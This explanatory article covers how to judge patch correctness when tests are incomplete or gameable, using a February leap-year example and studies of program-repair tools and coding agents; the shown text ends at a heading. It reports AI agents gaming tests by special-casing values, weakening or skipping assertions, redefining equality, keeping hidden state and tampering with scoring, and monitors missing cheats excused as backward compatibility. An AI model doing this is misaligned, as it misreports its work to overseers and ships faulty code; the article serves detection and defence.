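# Verifying that a software patch is correct when its tests are incomplete or can be gamed

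## What a passing test suite shows and does not show

A software patch is a change to a program's source code, usually to fix a fault or add a feature. Before merging a patch into a shared project, programmers normally run the project's test suite, a set of automated checks that each run part of the program and compare the result with the right answer. In most projects, passing these tests is the main requirement for merging, and a patch that fails goes back to its author. A patch that passes may still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the program's behaviour and the author may have fitted the patch to them, on purpose or without noticing.

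Researchers who study automated program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the given test suite. They call it correct if it gives the intended behaviour on every permitted input and breaks nothing else. Many plausible patches are incorrect, and this matters more now that language models write so much code. A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its code over many steps, can keep trying changes until the tests pass. The usual benchmarks for such agents, many of them modelled on SWE-bench, also count passes. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a SWE-bench submission as successful when the patch applies and the associated tests pass. Anyone deciding whether to merge a patch or interpreting a model's score therefore needs to know how strongly passing the tests indicates that a patch is correct.

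### Tests, oracles and specifications

A test runs the code on an input and checks the outcome with an assertion, a line that states a condition and signals failure if the condition is false. In the assertion `assert days_in_february(2024) == 29`, the number 29 came from a person who knows the calendar. If that person had written 28 by mistake, a correct patch would fail the test. Testers use the word oracle for whatever decides that an observed behaviour is right. An oracle can be a value that somebody wrote down, another program, a general property of the output, a proof or a human reviewer. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies of patch validation, points out that running more tests samples more behaviour but does not check that the expected answers are right.

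The oracle should be based on a specification, which states what the program must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Most projects have no complete specification, only a bug report, some documentation and the habits of their users. A test is one worked example of a rule that perhaps nobody has written out in full.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from real bugs and feature requests on GitHub. It distinguishes two kinds of test by running each project's tests before and after applying the reference patch, which is the fix the developers accepted. A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference patch and passes after it, so it shows whether the reported problem has gone away. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that a patch hasn't broken what already worked. The median task has 51 additional tests of existing functionality, but only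 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. The other 60% have only one test to show whether the patch fixed the issue.

### Three patches for February

Take a function that returns the number of days in February. Here `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4.

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

A user complains that the function returns 29 for 1900, when February had 28 days. The code lacks two exceptions in the Gregorian rule. A year divisible by 100 is not a leap year, unless it is also divisible by 400, as 2000 is. Suppose the specification applies this rule to every year from 1 to 3000, even though the calendar dates only from 1582. The function is then wrong only for the 23 century years that are not divisible by 400.

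The test suite has three tests. One requires 28 for 1900, and it is the fail-to-pass test. The pass-to-pass tests require 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. Three patches arrive, each replacing the body of the function:

```python
# Patch A
if year == 1900:
    return 28
return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

# Patch B
return 29 if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0 else 28

# Patch C
leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
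return 29 if leap else 28
```

| | 1900 (test) | 2023 (test) | 2024 (test) | 2000 (no test) | 2100 (no test) | Wrong years, 1 to 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29, wrong | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29, wrong | 23 |
| Patch A | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29, wrong | 22 |
| Patch B | 28 | 28 | 29 | 28, wrong | 28 | 7 |
| Patch C | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 | 0 |

All three patches pass, but only Patch C is correct. Patch A special-cases the year in the test, returning the answer that the test requires and leaving the other 22 faulty years unfixed. The number of wrong inputs is a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do. Patch B is wrong in only seven years, but these are 400, 800 and so on up to 2800, including 2000, and the original function handled all of them correctly. A company with many dates from 2000 in its database would probably prefer Patch A, which introduces no new errors.

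An additional test for the year 2100 would have exposed Patch A but not Patch B, and one for 2000 would have exposed only Patch B.

### Incomplete suites and gameable suites

The February suite is incomplete because no test runs the function on any century year except 1900. It can also be gamed, because an author who can read the tests can pass them without implementing any calendar rule, as Patch A does. These two defects need separate treatment, though people tend to confuse them.

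Patch B passes because the tests are incomplete, not because anyone gamed them. Its author may never have seen the tests and may believe that the rule stops at 100. Hiding the tests would not have changed the outcome.

A suite with one test for each of the 3,000 permitted years would be complete. Special-casing would no longer work as a cheat, because a function that returns the right answer for all 3,000 inputs is correct, however ugly the code. But the suite could still be gamed. An author who can edit the test files can loosen an assertion or delete a test. If the patched code runs in the same process as the tests, it might end that process early with a status code that the test runner treats as success. Adding tests doesn't prevent this kind of tampering. Preventing it requires a test setup that the patch cannot interfere with, just as preventing special-casing with an incomplete suite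 requires tests that the author cannot see.

Neither defect requires a dishonest author. A patch is overfitted if it passes the tests used to make or choose it but fails on other required behaviour. Well-meaning people and search programs both produce overfitted patches.

### What a pass is worth

The evidence in a pass depends on how often incorrect patches pass too, and on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these. Write *p* for the share of candidate patches that are correct before testing, *t* for the rate at which correct patches pass, and *f* for the rate at which incorrect ones pass (false acceptance). Then

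P(correct, given a pass) = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose 20% of candidate patches are correct, and the test suite passes 95% of correct patches and 10% of incorrect ones. The other 5% of correct patches are wrongly rejected, which can happen when a test requires the exact wording of an error message in the reference patch. Of 1,000 candidates, 190 of the 200 correct patches pass, and so do 80 of the 800 incorrect ones. A passing patch therefore has about a 70% chance of being correct (190 out of 270).

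If only 1% of 10,000 candidates are correct, the same tests pass 95 correct patches and 990 incorrect ones. The probability that a passing patch is correct drops to 9%. To raise it to 90% at this base rate, the suite could let through only about one in 940 incorrect patches.

These rates are made up for illustration. The 10% false acceptance rate depends on both the test suite and the source of the patches. For example, a patch that always returns 28 fails the three February tests, but every patch like A or B passes them.

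It is tempting to think that a low base rate is harmless if candidates are cheap, since one can generate more of them until something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all, so that *a*/*s* is the Bayes fraction above. If someone draws *N* independent candidates for a task and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

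(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 while the first stays constant. With the 1% base rate, the chance of ending with a correct passing patch is about 1% after one attempt, 6% after ten, and just under 9% after a hundred, where it levels off. After a hundred attempts, the search is almost certain to return a passing patch, but that patch is wrong about 91% of the time.

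In this formula, a pass is equally strong evidence of correctness whether it comes from the first candidate or the hundredth. In practice, a later pass is usually weaker evidence, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 20% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct, and nobody can tell which is which. With the same tests throughout, a patch that passes on the first attempt has a 53% chance of being correct. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the task is probably hard, and the chance falls to 27%. If it comes on the twentieth, the chance is 12%.

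In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models of that year write solutions to short Python exercises, kept those that passed the exercises' ordinary unit tests, and ran a much larger hidden suite on them. Weaker models had higher rates of false passes, meaning solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger suite. When the team assigned a penalty to each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computation used, and could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty. The study treated solutions that passed the larger suite as correct, so any errors that suite missed would make the true rate of false passes higher.

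*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the error rate among accepted answers changes with the number of attempts needed to get one. Human experts re-marked answers to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. For problems where an accepted answer turned up within two attempts, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. The figure was 35% at three to four attempts and 49% at five to eight. Code and mathematics have different verifiers, so these percentages do not carry over to code, but the error rate rises with the number of attempts, as the calculation predicts.

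Search can also weaken the evidence a pass provides. An author who keeps revising until the tests pass will submit a passing patch whether or not it is correct. For that final patch, *t* and *f* are both close to 100%, so the suite no longer distinguishes correct patches from incorrect ones. The tests were useful for rejecting earlier attempts, but running them again at the end adds almost no evidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that once a test result has influenced the patch, the test still belongs in the regression record but should not count as unseen validation.

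### GenProg and its re-examination

Much of this came to light through GenProg, a tool that repairs ordinary existing software with no formal specification. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced its method. The tool needs a faulty program, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails. It finds statements that run during the failing tests and makes random edits there, deleting code or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program. It scores each variant by how many tests it passes. Variants with high scores are more likely to be kept for the next round, where the tool recombines and mutates them, until one passes every test or time runs out. The search uses the test suite as its specification, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes existing test suites as encoding both the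 defect and the required functionality.

GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines, at an average of $7.32 per successful repair, according to *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), SIGEVO's notice of the prize the work won.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the 414 patches that GenProg had reported. Only 110 were even plausible, and the other 304 gave wrong output on at least one input from the tests that had supposedly accepted them.

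The fault lay in how the tests determined success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the tool finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", and did not check the image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script that was testing it. If this made the script crash in a certain way, GenProg's harness recorded a pass. Of 196 reported PHP patches, 29 were plausible. The tests were gamed without any intent to cheat, because GenProg's search kept whatever patches scored well.

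Qi and colleagues judged 5 of the 414 patches correct, covering 2 of the 105 defects. Those 5 were 4.5% of the 110 plausible patches, the ones that passed the tests. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they produced a test that it fails. Most of the plausible patches, 104 of the 110, amounted to a single deletion of functionality. If a feature misbehaved in one test and no other test used it, removing the feature was the easiest way to pass. One such patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and so reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. The team also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for at least as many defects as GenProg did.

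Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests to expose the incorrect patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of which passed the tests but were wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. It probably could not have generated most of the correct patches. When none of a tool's candidate patches is correct, a stronger suite can only reject the wrong ones, which still helps anyone who would have merged them.

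Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured overfitting under tighter control. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small C programs assigned in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. The researchers used GenProg to repair programs with the instructor's suite, then ran the other suite on the patched programs. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. Removing unnecessary edits from the patches did not help.

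One of their cases resembles the February function. A student's program to return the median of three integers passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg, this time using the generated tests, found a patch that passed all six. Many of those tests used repeated numbers, such as 0, 0 and 1, which hid a lot of bad logic. The repaired program passed only five of the instructor's tests. Given 6, 2 and 8, in that order, it returned 8 instead of 6.

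The students overfitted too. Their final versions often failed some of the held-out tests, and the difference between their patches and the tools' patches was not statistically significant. The students never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many had run and how many had passed on each submission. Seeing these scores repeatedly was apparently enough to lead them to overfit, but they were beginners working on programs of 13 to 24 lines, so the finding may not apply to professional work.

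*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 69 real defects and measured how many of the passing patches available to two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, were correct. For 45 of the defects, the tools' space of possible edits contained no correct patch, and for 15 of the remaining 24 it contained at most one. Incorrect patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to a thousand to one, so someone who picked a passing patch at random would almost never pick a correct one. For PHP the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attributed this to its test suite, which had ten times as many tests as any other program's in the study.

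They also found, surprisingly, that tools allowed to make more kinds of edit often found correct patches for fewer defects, even though correct patches for more defects were within reach. The extra candidates used up testing time, and some of them passed the tests before the correct patch did. The ratios apply only to those tools, although coding agents have the same problem in milder form. In one audit that Wu and colleagues examine, the projects' wider tests rejected 68 of 877 plausible patches.

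SPR and Prophet did better than GenProg because they had a richer set of edits and tried candidate patches in a better order. Prophet learned the typical features of good patches from past human fixes and tested the most likely candidates first. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 defects, and for 15 of those 19, the first patch to pass the tests was correct.

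## Recognising a patch that games its tests

GenProg gamed its tests by accident, but a coding agent can read the tests and write code just to pass them. Such gaming usually leaves traces in the diff, which lists the lines a patch removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus). Reading the diff takes minutes and needs no new tests, so it comes first. Most of the real cases below come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which gave coding agents tasks they could pass only by cheating.

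### The forms and their signs

Special-casing is the simplest form, as in Patch A's `if year == 1900`. The sign is a value in the new code that also appears in a test, and that the specification gives no reason to treat differently from similar values. The value can also be a name. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-4.1 wrote code that checked for the attribute name `other_method`, which a test used, and then swapped in a class that returned the string needed to pass the test. A program can also look up the expected answers while it runs, so a line that opens a test file is another sign.

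A weakened assertion leaves the fault in place and changes the test:

```diff
- assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
+ assert days_in_february(1900) in (28, 29)
```

The original, faulty function passes this version of the test. Deleting the assertion has the same effect and is easier to overlook in a long diff, since nothing replaces the missing line. Any change to an existing test is suspect if the task did not require new behaviour there.

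Skipping a test is more discreet still:

```diff
+ @pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
  def test_1900():
      assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
```

A patch can leave an assertion in place but stop the test runner from running it, so the summary shows no failures. Comparing the number of tests that ran before and after the patch exposes this, as well as deleted test files. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

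In Python, the `==` sign runs a method called `__eq__`, which a programmer can redefine. The function below is wrong for every leap year, yet it passes all three February tests:

```python
class Days(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def days_in_february(year):
    return Days(28)
```

GPT-5 did much the same in Django, a web framework, where a test required one error code to equal two different strings. It wrapped the code in a class that compared equal to any string. Reviewers can spot this trick by looking for a new definition of equality in a patch whose task doesn't involve comparisons. They can confirm it if a comparison that should be false, such as `days_in_february(2023) == 99`, returns true.

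Other patches count how often a test has called the function:

```python
calls = 0

def days_in_february(year):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return 29 if calls == 3 else 28
```

A patch that picks its answers by counting calls passes all the tests if they run in the order 1900, 2023, 2024, but fails if they run in a different order or twice in the same process. Claude Sonnet 3.7 combined a counter with special-casing. Its code recognised the exact database settings in a test and gave a different answer on the second call. OpenAI's o3 made its stored state harder to spot. In its patch, a "less than" comparison between two objects set a flag that changed whether they later counted as equal. In each case, the result depends on something other than the function's inputs.

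Some patches interfere with the program that runs the tests or records the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 had replaced a time function to distort a scoring program's results. Such patches change test configuration, build scripts or standard functions when the task gives no reason to. Running the tests in a setup that the patch cannot alter is a better defence than trying to recognise every variant.

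*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a borderline form of test gaming called a heuristic solution, which follows some method but does not solve the problem in general. One example solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Similarly, a function for the number of days in February could return 28 for every year after 2100 and be right about three times in four. A heuristic solution can be recognised by a default answer with no argument that it is correct. The paper also retells a story about GenProg, which once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. This passed because the check required only that the output be in order.

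### Honest patches that look the same

Each of these signs also turns up in good code. Sweden had a 30 February in 1712, after a muddled attempt to change calendars, so a function that handles Swedish dates needs a line like this:

```python
if country == "SE" and year == 1712:
    return 30
```

A special case for 1712 in a Swedish calendar function resembles Patch A, since it gives a single year its own answer and would probably come with a test for that year. But it has a reason outside the tests, because Sweden's only 30-day February was in 1712, whereas 1900 is one of 23 years that the original function got wrong for the same reason. Programmers also have legitimate reasons to redefine equality, for instance so that two fractions count as equal when their values are, and a cache has to remember earlier calls.

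Faulty tests make gaming harder to recognise. If a suite required February 2024 to have 28 days, a correct patch would fail until somebody changed the test. Gabor and colleagues found that the tests for nine of 154 problems accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. They concede that an agent that changes such a test so that every correct answer passes may be doing something desirable.

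Correcting a faulty test can still count as cheating. In one example, Zhong and colleagues had inverted an assertion from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, so that it required the opposite of correct behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected it and added a comment explaining why the altered condition made no sense in Python. This counted as cheating because the instructions forbade changing tests and told the agent to stop and report a flawed one.

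A sensible rule is to fix a test in a separate patch, where the author gives the old expected value, the new one and the sentence of the specification that shows which is correct. Someone other than the author should approve that patch.

### How often agents game an impossible test

To measure gaming without having to judge intent, Zhong and colleagues took 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench and 103 single-function tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They had a language model alter each task's tests in two ways. In the one-off variant, it changed a single expected value. For the February function, the changed test might require 29 days for 1900. In the conflicting variant, it kept the original assertion and added a contradictory one, so the suite would require both 28 and 29.

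No correct patch can pass either variant. For the repository tasks, the team checked this by running the altered tests on the reference patch and on the unpatched program, and dropped any task where either one passed. The team had no reference solutions for the contest problems, so it could not check them this way.

The agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. They were instructed to follow the specification over the tests, and to stop and explain if the two disagreed. Because the tests contradicted the specification, agents could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often they gamed the tests.

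GPT-5, the best performer on the original benchmarks, passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off single-function tasks. More capable models generally gamed more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents gamed the altered version of a task more often when the original was easy than when it was hard, perhaps because an agent has to understand a codebase even to cheat in it.

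Models that cheat equally often can do different amounts of damage. On the one-off repository tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, which puts a known error into the program. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, and an edit that restores the right value doesn't harm the program. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods (editing tests, redefining equality, keeping hidden state and special-casing) in more than 14% of their successful cheats. A reviewer who looks only for edited tests would catch most of the Claude models' cheats on the conflicting tasks but miss many by OpenAI's models.

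Zhong and colleagues then varied the working conditions. All the figures below are for conflicting tasks.

| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest prompt to strictest | Single-function | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Looser prompt to strict | Repository | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Looser prompt to strict | Repository | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
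| One submission to several | Repository | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Adding an option to stop and flag the task | Repository | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Adding an option to stop and flag the task | Repository | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt asked the agent to implement the function and pass all the tests without modifying them, which is only possible by cheating when the task is impossible. The strictest prompt asked it to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain any that it found. GPT-5's low cheating rates on single-function tasks therefore depend heavily on the prompt. The wording helped much less on repository tasks. Newer evidence from security tasks is similar. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that a strict prompt cut cheating across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%, though prompting increased cheating in four of them.

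For GPT-5 on repository tasks, the option to stop reduced test gaming more than any prompt wording did. Without it, an agent that had correctly reported a bad test had to keep submitting and was repeatedly told that its work had failed. With the option, the agent could end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help. This lowered performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

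Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still special-case the tests or redefine equality, because both changes are made in the program itself.

### Monitors, held-out tests and edit detection

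Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a known violation, so the benchmark can also test monitors. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which read the record of an agent's work and decided whether it cheated. These monitors caught 86–89% of the violations on single-function tasks. On repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

In some of the cases the monitor missed, the agent had given a plausible justification for its code. In one task, Django's MySQL code used the outdated option names `db` and `passwd`, and the agent had to switch it to `database` and `password`. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this because the new code did support both names, but it missed that the new name should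 have taken precedence.

The arithmetic for how much to trust a test pass also applies to a clean report from such a monitor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing patches are gamed, and the monitor never flags a patch that isn't gamed. If it catches 88% of the gamed patches, 12 remain among the 912 it clears, or 1.3%. If it catches only half, 50 remain among 950, or 5.3%, which is still about half the original 10% risk.

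Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on their 154 contest problems, nearly all of which an agent could solve without gaming the tests. One detector used held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests), another recorded any change to the test files, and the third used language models to judge the final code. A person then reviewed every solution that a detector had flagged. The main comparison covered three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

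Held-out tests were a rough guide to gaming. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were gamed, three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests. Some special-cased solutions failed even the visible tests, so anyone who inspects only passing patches will undercount attempts at gaming.

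A check for edited files found that only Gemini had changed any, and in every case the program it submitted was correct. Gemini had usually deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. Checking for edits takes little effort and shows fairly conclusively whether a file changed, but it doesn't show whether the change did any harm.

The judges did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution, which contained an adjustable parameter, and missed no confirmed case. But there were only twelve confirmed cases in all, and because people mostly reviewed flagged solutions, a trick that every detector missed could have gone uncounted. GPT-5 also missed two cases on a problem with a wrong test. The judges saw the problem and the code but not the tests, so a wrong answer written to satisfy a wrong test could look like an ordinary mistake. A judge that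 compares the patch with the tests would have a better chance of catching such cases.

These results are better than the monitors' results on ImpossibleBench, most likely because a contest solution fits in one file. For a patch to a real project, the 42–65% range is the safer estimate, at least for models of that generation.

### Rates for current models

The models in both studies are now old. The most recent public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

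GPT-5's 76% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that gaming has almost vanished. ImpossibleBench counts passes, after up to ten attempts, on tasks that can't be passed honestly. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and a broader definition of cheating, which includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but doesn't involve tests.

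*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes between what a model does when no solution exists and whether it takes a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Even small differences in set-up can affect the results. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 gamed four of their nine ambiguous problems, but almost none of the impossible single-function tasks in ImpossibleBench. They suggest that a model is more likely to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is false. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid impossible tasks by planting detectable shortcuts in command-line and coding tasks.

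Only the large gaps between models in the tracker are informative. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

None of these rates measures how many of the patches submitted to a particular project are gamed. User complaints can't be used to estimate that number either, because nobody knows how many sessions produced no report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, 45 of them labelled as test tampering.

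### One accepted cheat leads to others

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so a gamed patch that is accepted can do harm beyond its own error. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this in 17 experiments with impossible single-function problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions forbade special-casing and changes to the tests, and let agents abort and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each automatically labelled accepted or rejected based on the visible tests.

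In this record, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts others. When Vaid planted the record instead and varied only the number of accepted cheats, including one rather than none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

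Much of the effect came from the word "accepted". Lone agents with no cheat to look at broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents that were not told this and had an empty record broke it in 4 of 68. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better than rejection, provided they came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

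This gives reviewers a reason to search the rest of the project after finding one gamed patch. Searching for the same text will not be enough, because in Vaid's first experiment every agent that cheated after seeing an example wrote its own code. It also seems wise to remove the bad code from any record that agents read, rather than only marking it as rejected, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removal stops the spread. These agents had no honest way to pass, so a bad example may well have less influence on solvable tasks.

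### A checklist for reading a diff

The checks below use Patch A as the example and start with the quickest. The author's explanation comes last because a plausible one can make a reader miss a fault, as happened with the MySQL options.

1. List the changed files. Changes to tests, test configuration or build scripts each need a reason of their own. Patch A changes only the body of `days_in_february`.
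2. Run the original tests from a clean copy and compare the number that ran with the number before the patch. With Patch A, all three run and all three pass.
3. Look up every new fixed value in the tests and in the specification. The 1900 in Patch A appears in a test. It also appears in the user's complaint, but only as an example of the fault. The specification's rule depends on divisibility by 100 and 400, and Patch A uses neither number.
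4. Look for redefined comparisons and for results that depend on anything besides the inputs, such as a counter, the clock or a test file. Patch A has none.
5. Put the rule that the new code follows into one sentence and compare it with the specification. For Patch A the sentence is "every fourth year is a leap year, except 1900", which is not the Gregorian rule.
6. Try an input that falls under the same rule as the tested one but that no test uses. For 2100, Patch A returns 29 where the specification requires 28, so it is wrong whatever its author intended.
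7. Read the author's explanation and check it against the code. If Patch A arrived with the message "handle century years", the result for 2100 would already have refuted it.

Patch B passes most of the steps in this list. Its one new number, 100, comes directly from the specification, and the patch gives the right answer for 2100. A reader can catch it only at the fifth step, and only by remembering the exception for years divisible by 400.

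## Testing with checks the patch's author has not seen

A test for the year 2000 exposes the error in Patch B even if no reader spots the missing exception. Passing that test is stronger evidence that a patch is correct if the test was held out, meaning that the author saw neither its content nor its results until the patch was final. The author then can't have fitted the patch to the test.

### The procedure

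1. Before work on the patch begins, divide the checks into a visible set, which the author may run freely, and a held-out set.
2. Keep the held-out set where the author cannot reach it, and withhold its results as well as its content.
3. When the author declares the patch final, apply it to a clean copy of the project. Then restore the original test files and test configuration over any that the patch changed.
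4. Run both sets there once, with no network access, and check that every test ran.
5. If a held-out result leads to a revision, move that test to the visible set and write a new one for the next round.

A coding agent can usually read any file that its user account can. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) recommends keeping held-out data out of the agent's working directory, restricting the agent's file permissions or cutting off its internet access. Its researchers assembled the held-out data only after the agent had finished. The same approach works for patches if someone who has not read the patch writes the tests from the specification after the agent finishes.

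*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team's coding agents soon began to pass narrow tests by writing `return true`. The team now keeps many of its checks, written as complete user stories, outside the codebase, where agents cannot rewrite them to match the code. McCarthy does not report error rates.

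Restoring the test files does not prevent tricks inside the program. The `Days` class, which compares equal to everything, would pass a held-out test for any year because the test still uses `==`. It is safer to have the patched function print its answer in one process and to compare the printed text with the expected value in another.

The visible set is still necessary, since the agents in ImpossibleBench solved fewer ordinary tasks when they could see no tests.

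### Choosing what to hold out

Random inputs are inefficient for testing the February function. Patch A is wrong for 22 of the 3,000 permitted years, so a tester would need about 400 random years for a 95% chance of hitting one of them, and about 1,300 for Patch B. A better approach is to write a held-out test for each part of the rule in the specification. A test for 2300, a century year that is not divisible by 400, catches Patch A, and a test for 1600, which is divisible by 400, catches Patch B.

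The years 2100 and 2000 would test the same behavior, but an author could easily guess and special-case them. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) saw something similar when language models tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. An automatic loop scored each new version on a few known settings and kept it if it beat the best so far. After the search, Gallego ran the winning version once on a held-out setting.

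Three of the twelve cryptography task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and in each case at least one model wrote code specifically for that setting and passed the held-out check. Gallego then removed the hints and repeated the search. On one task, GPT-5.5's first program had run 2.31 times as fast as the original code on the held-out setting, but the program it wrote without the hint ran at 0.68 times the original's speed. Keeping the setting secret did not help when it came from a public standard that a model could guess, but problem sizes of 192 and 1536 exposed special-casing because the models had prepared only for powers of two.

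A held-out test must also be fair to correct patches. Suppose the reference patch for February put the leap-year rule in a new function called `is_leap_year`, and a held-out test calls that function. Patch C would fail that test despite being correct. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited 98 tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark. In 25 of them, at least one test needed a name or file path that the task description did not state and an agent could not infer. Parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. The request should therefore state every name that the held-out tests use.

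Held-out tests add most when they differ in kind from the visible ones. In the earlier example, 190 correct patches and 80 incorrect ones passed the visible suite. If a held-out suite also passes 95% of correct patches and 10% of incorrect ones, a patch that passes both suites has a 96% chance of being correct. But a held-out suite that misses the same errors as the visible one might pass half of those 80 incorrect patches, which would lower the figure to 82%. This may be one reason why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie, where Gabor and colleagues took them from each problem's existing tests.

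### Why each peek creates a target

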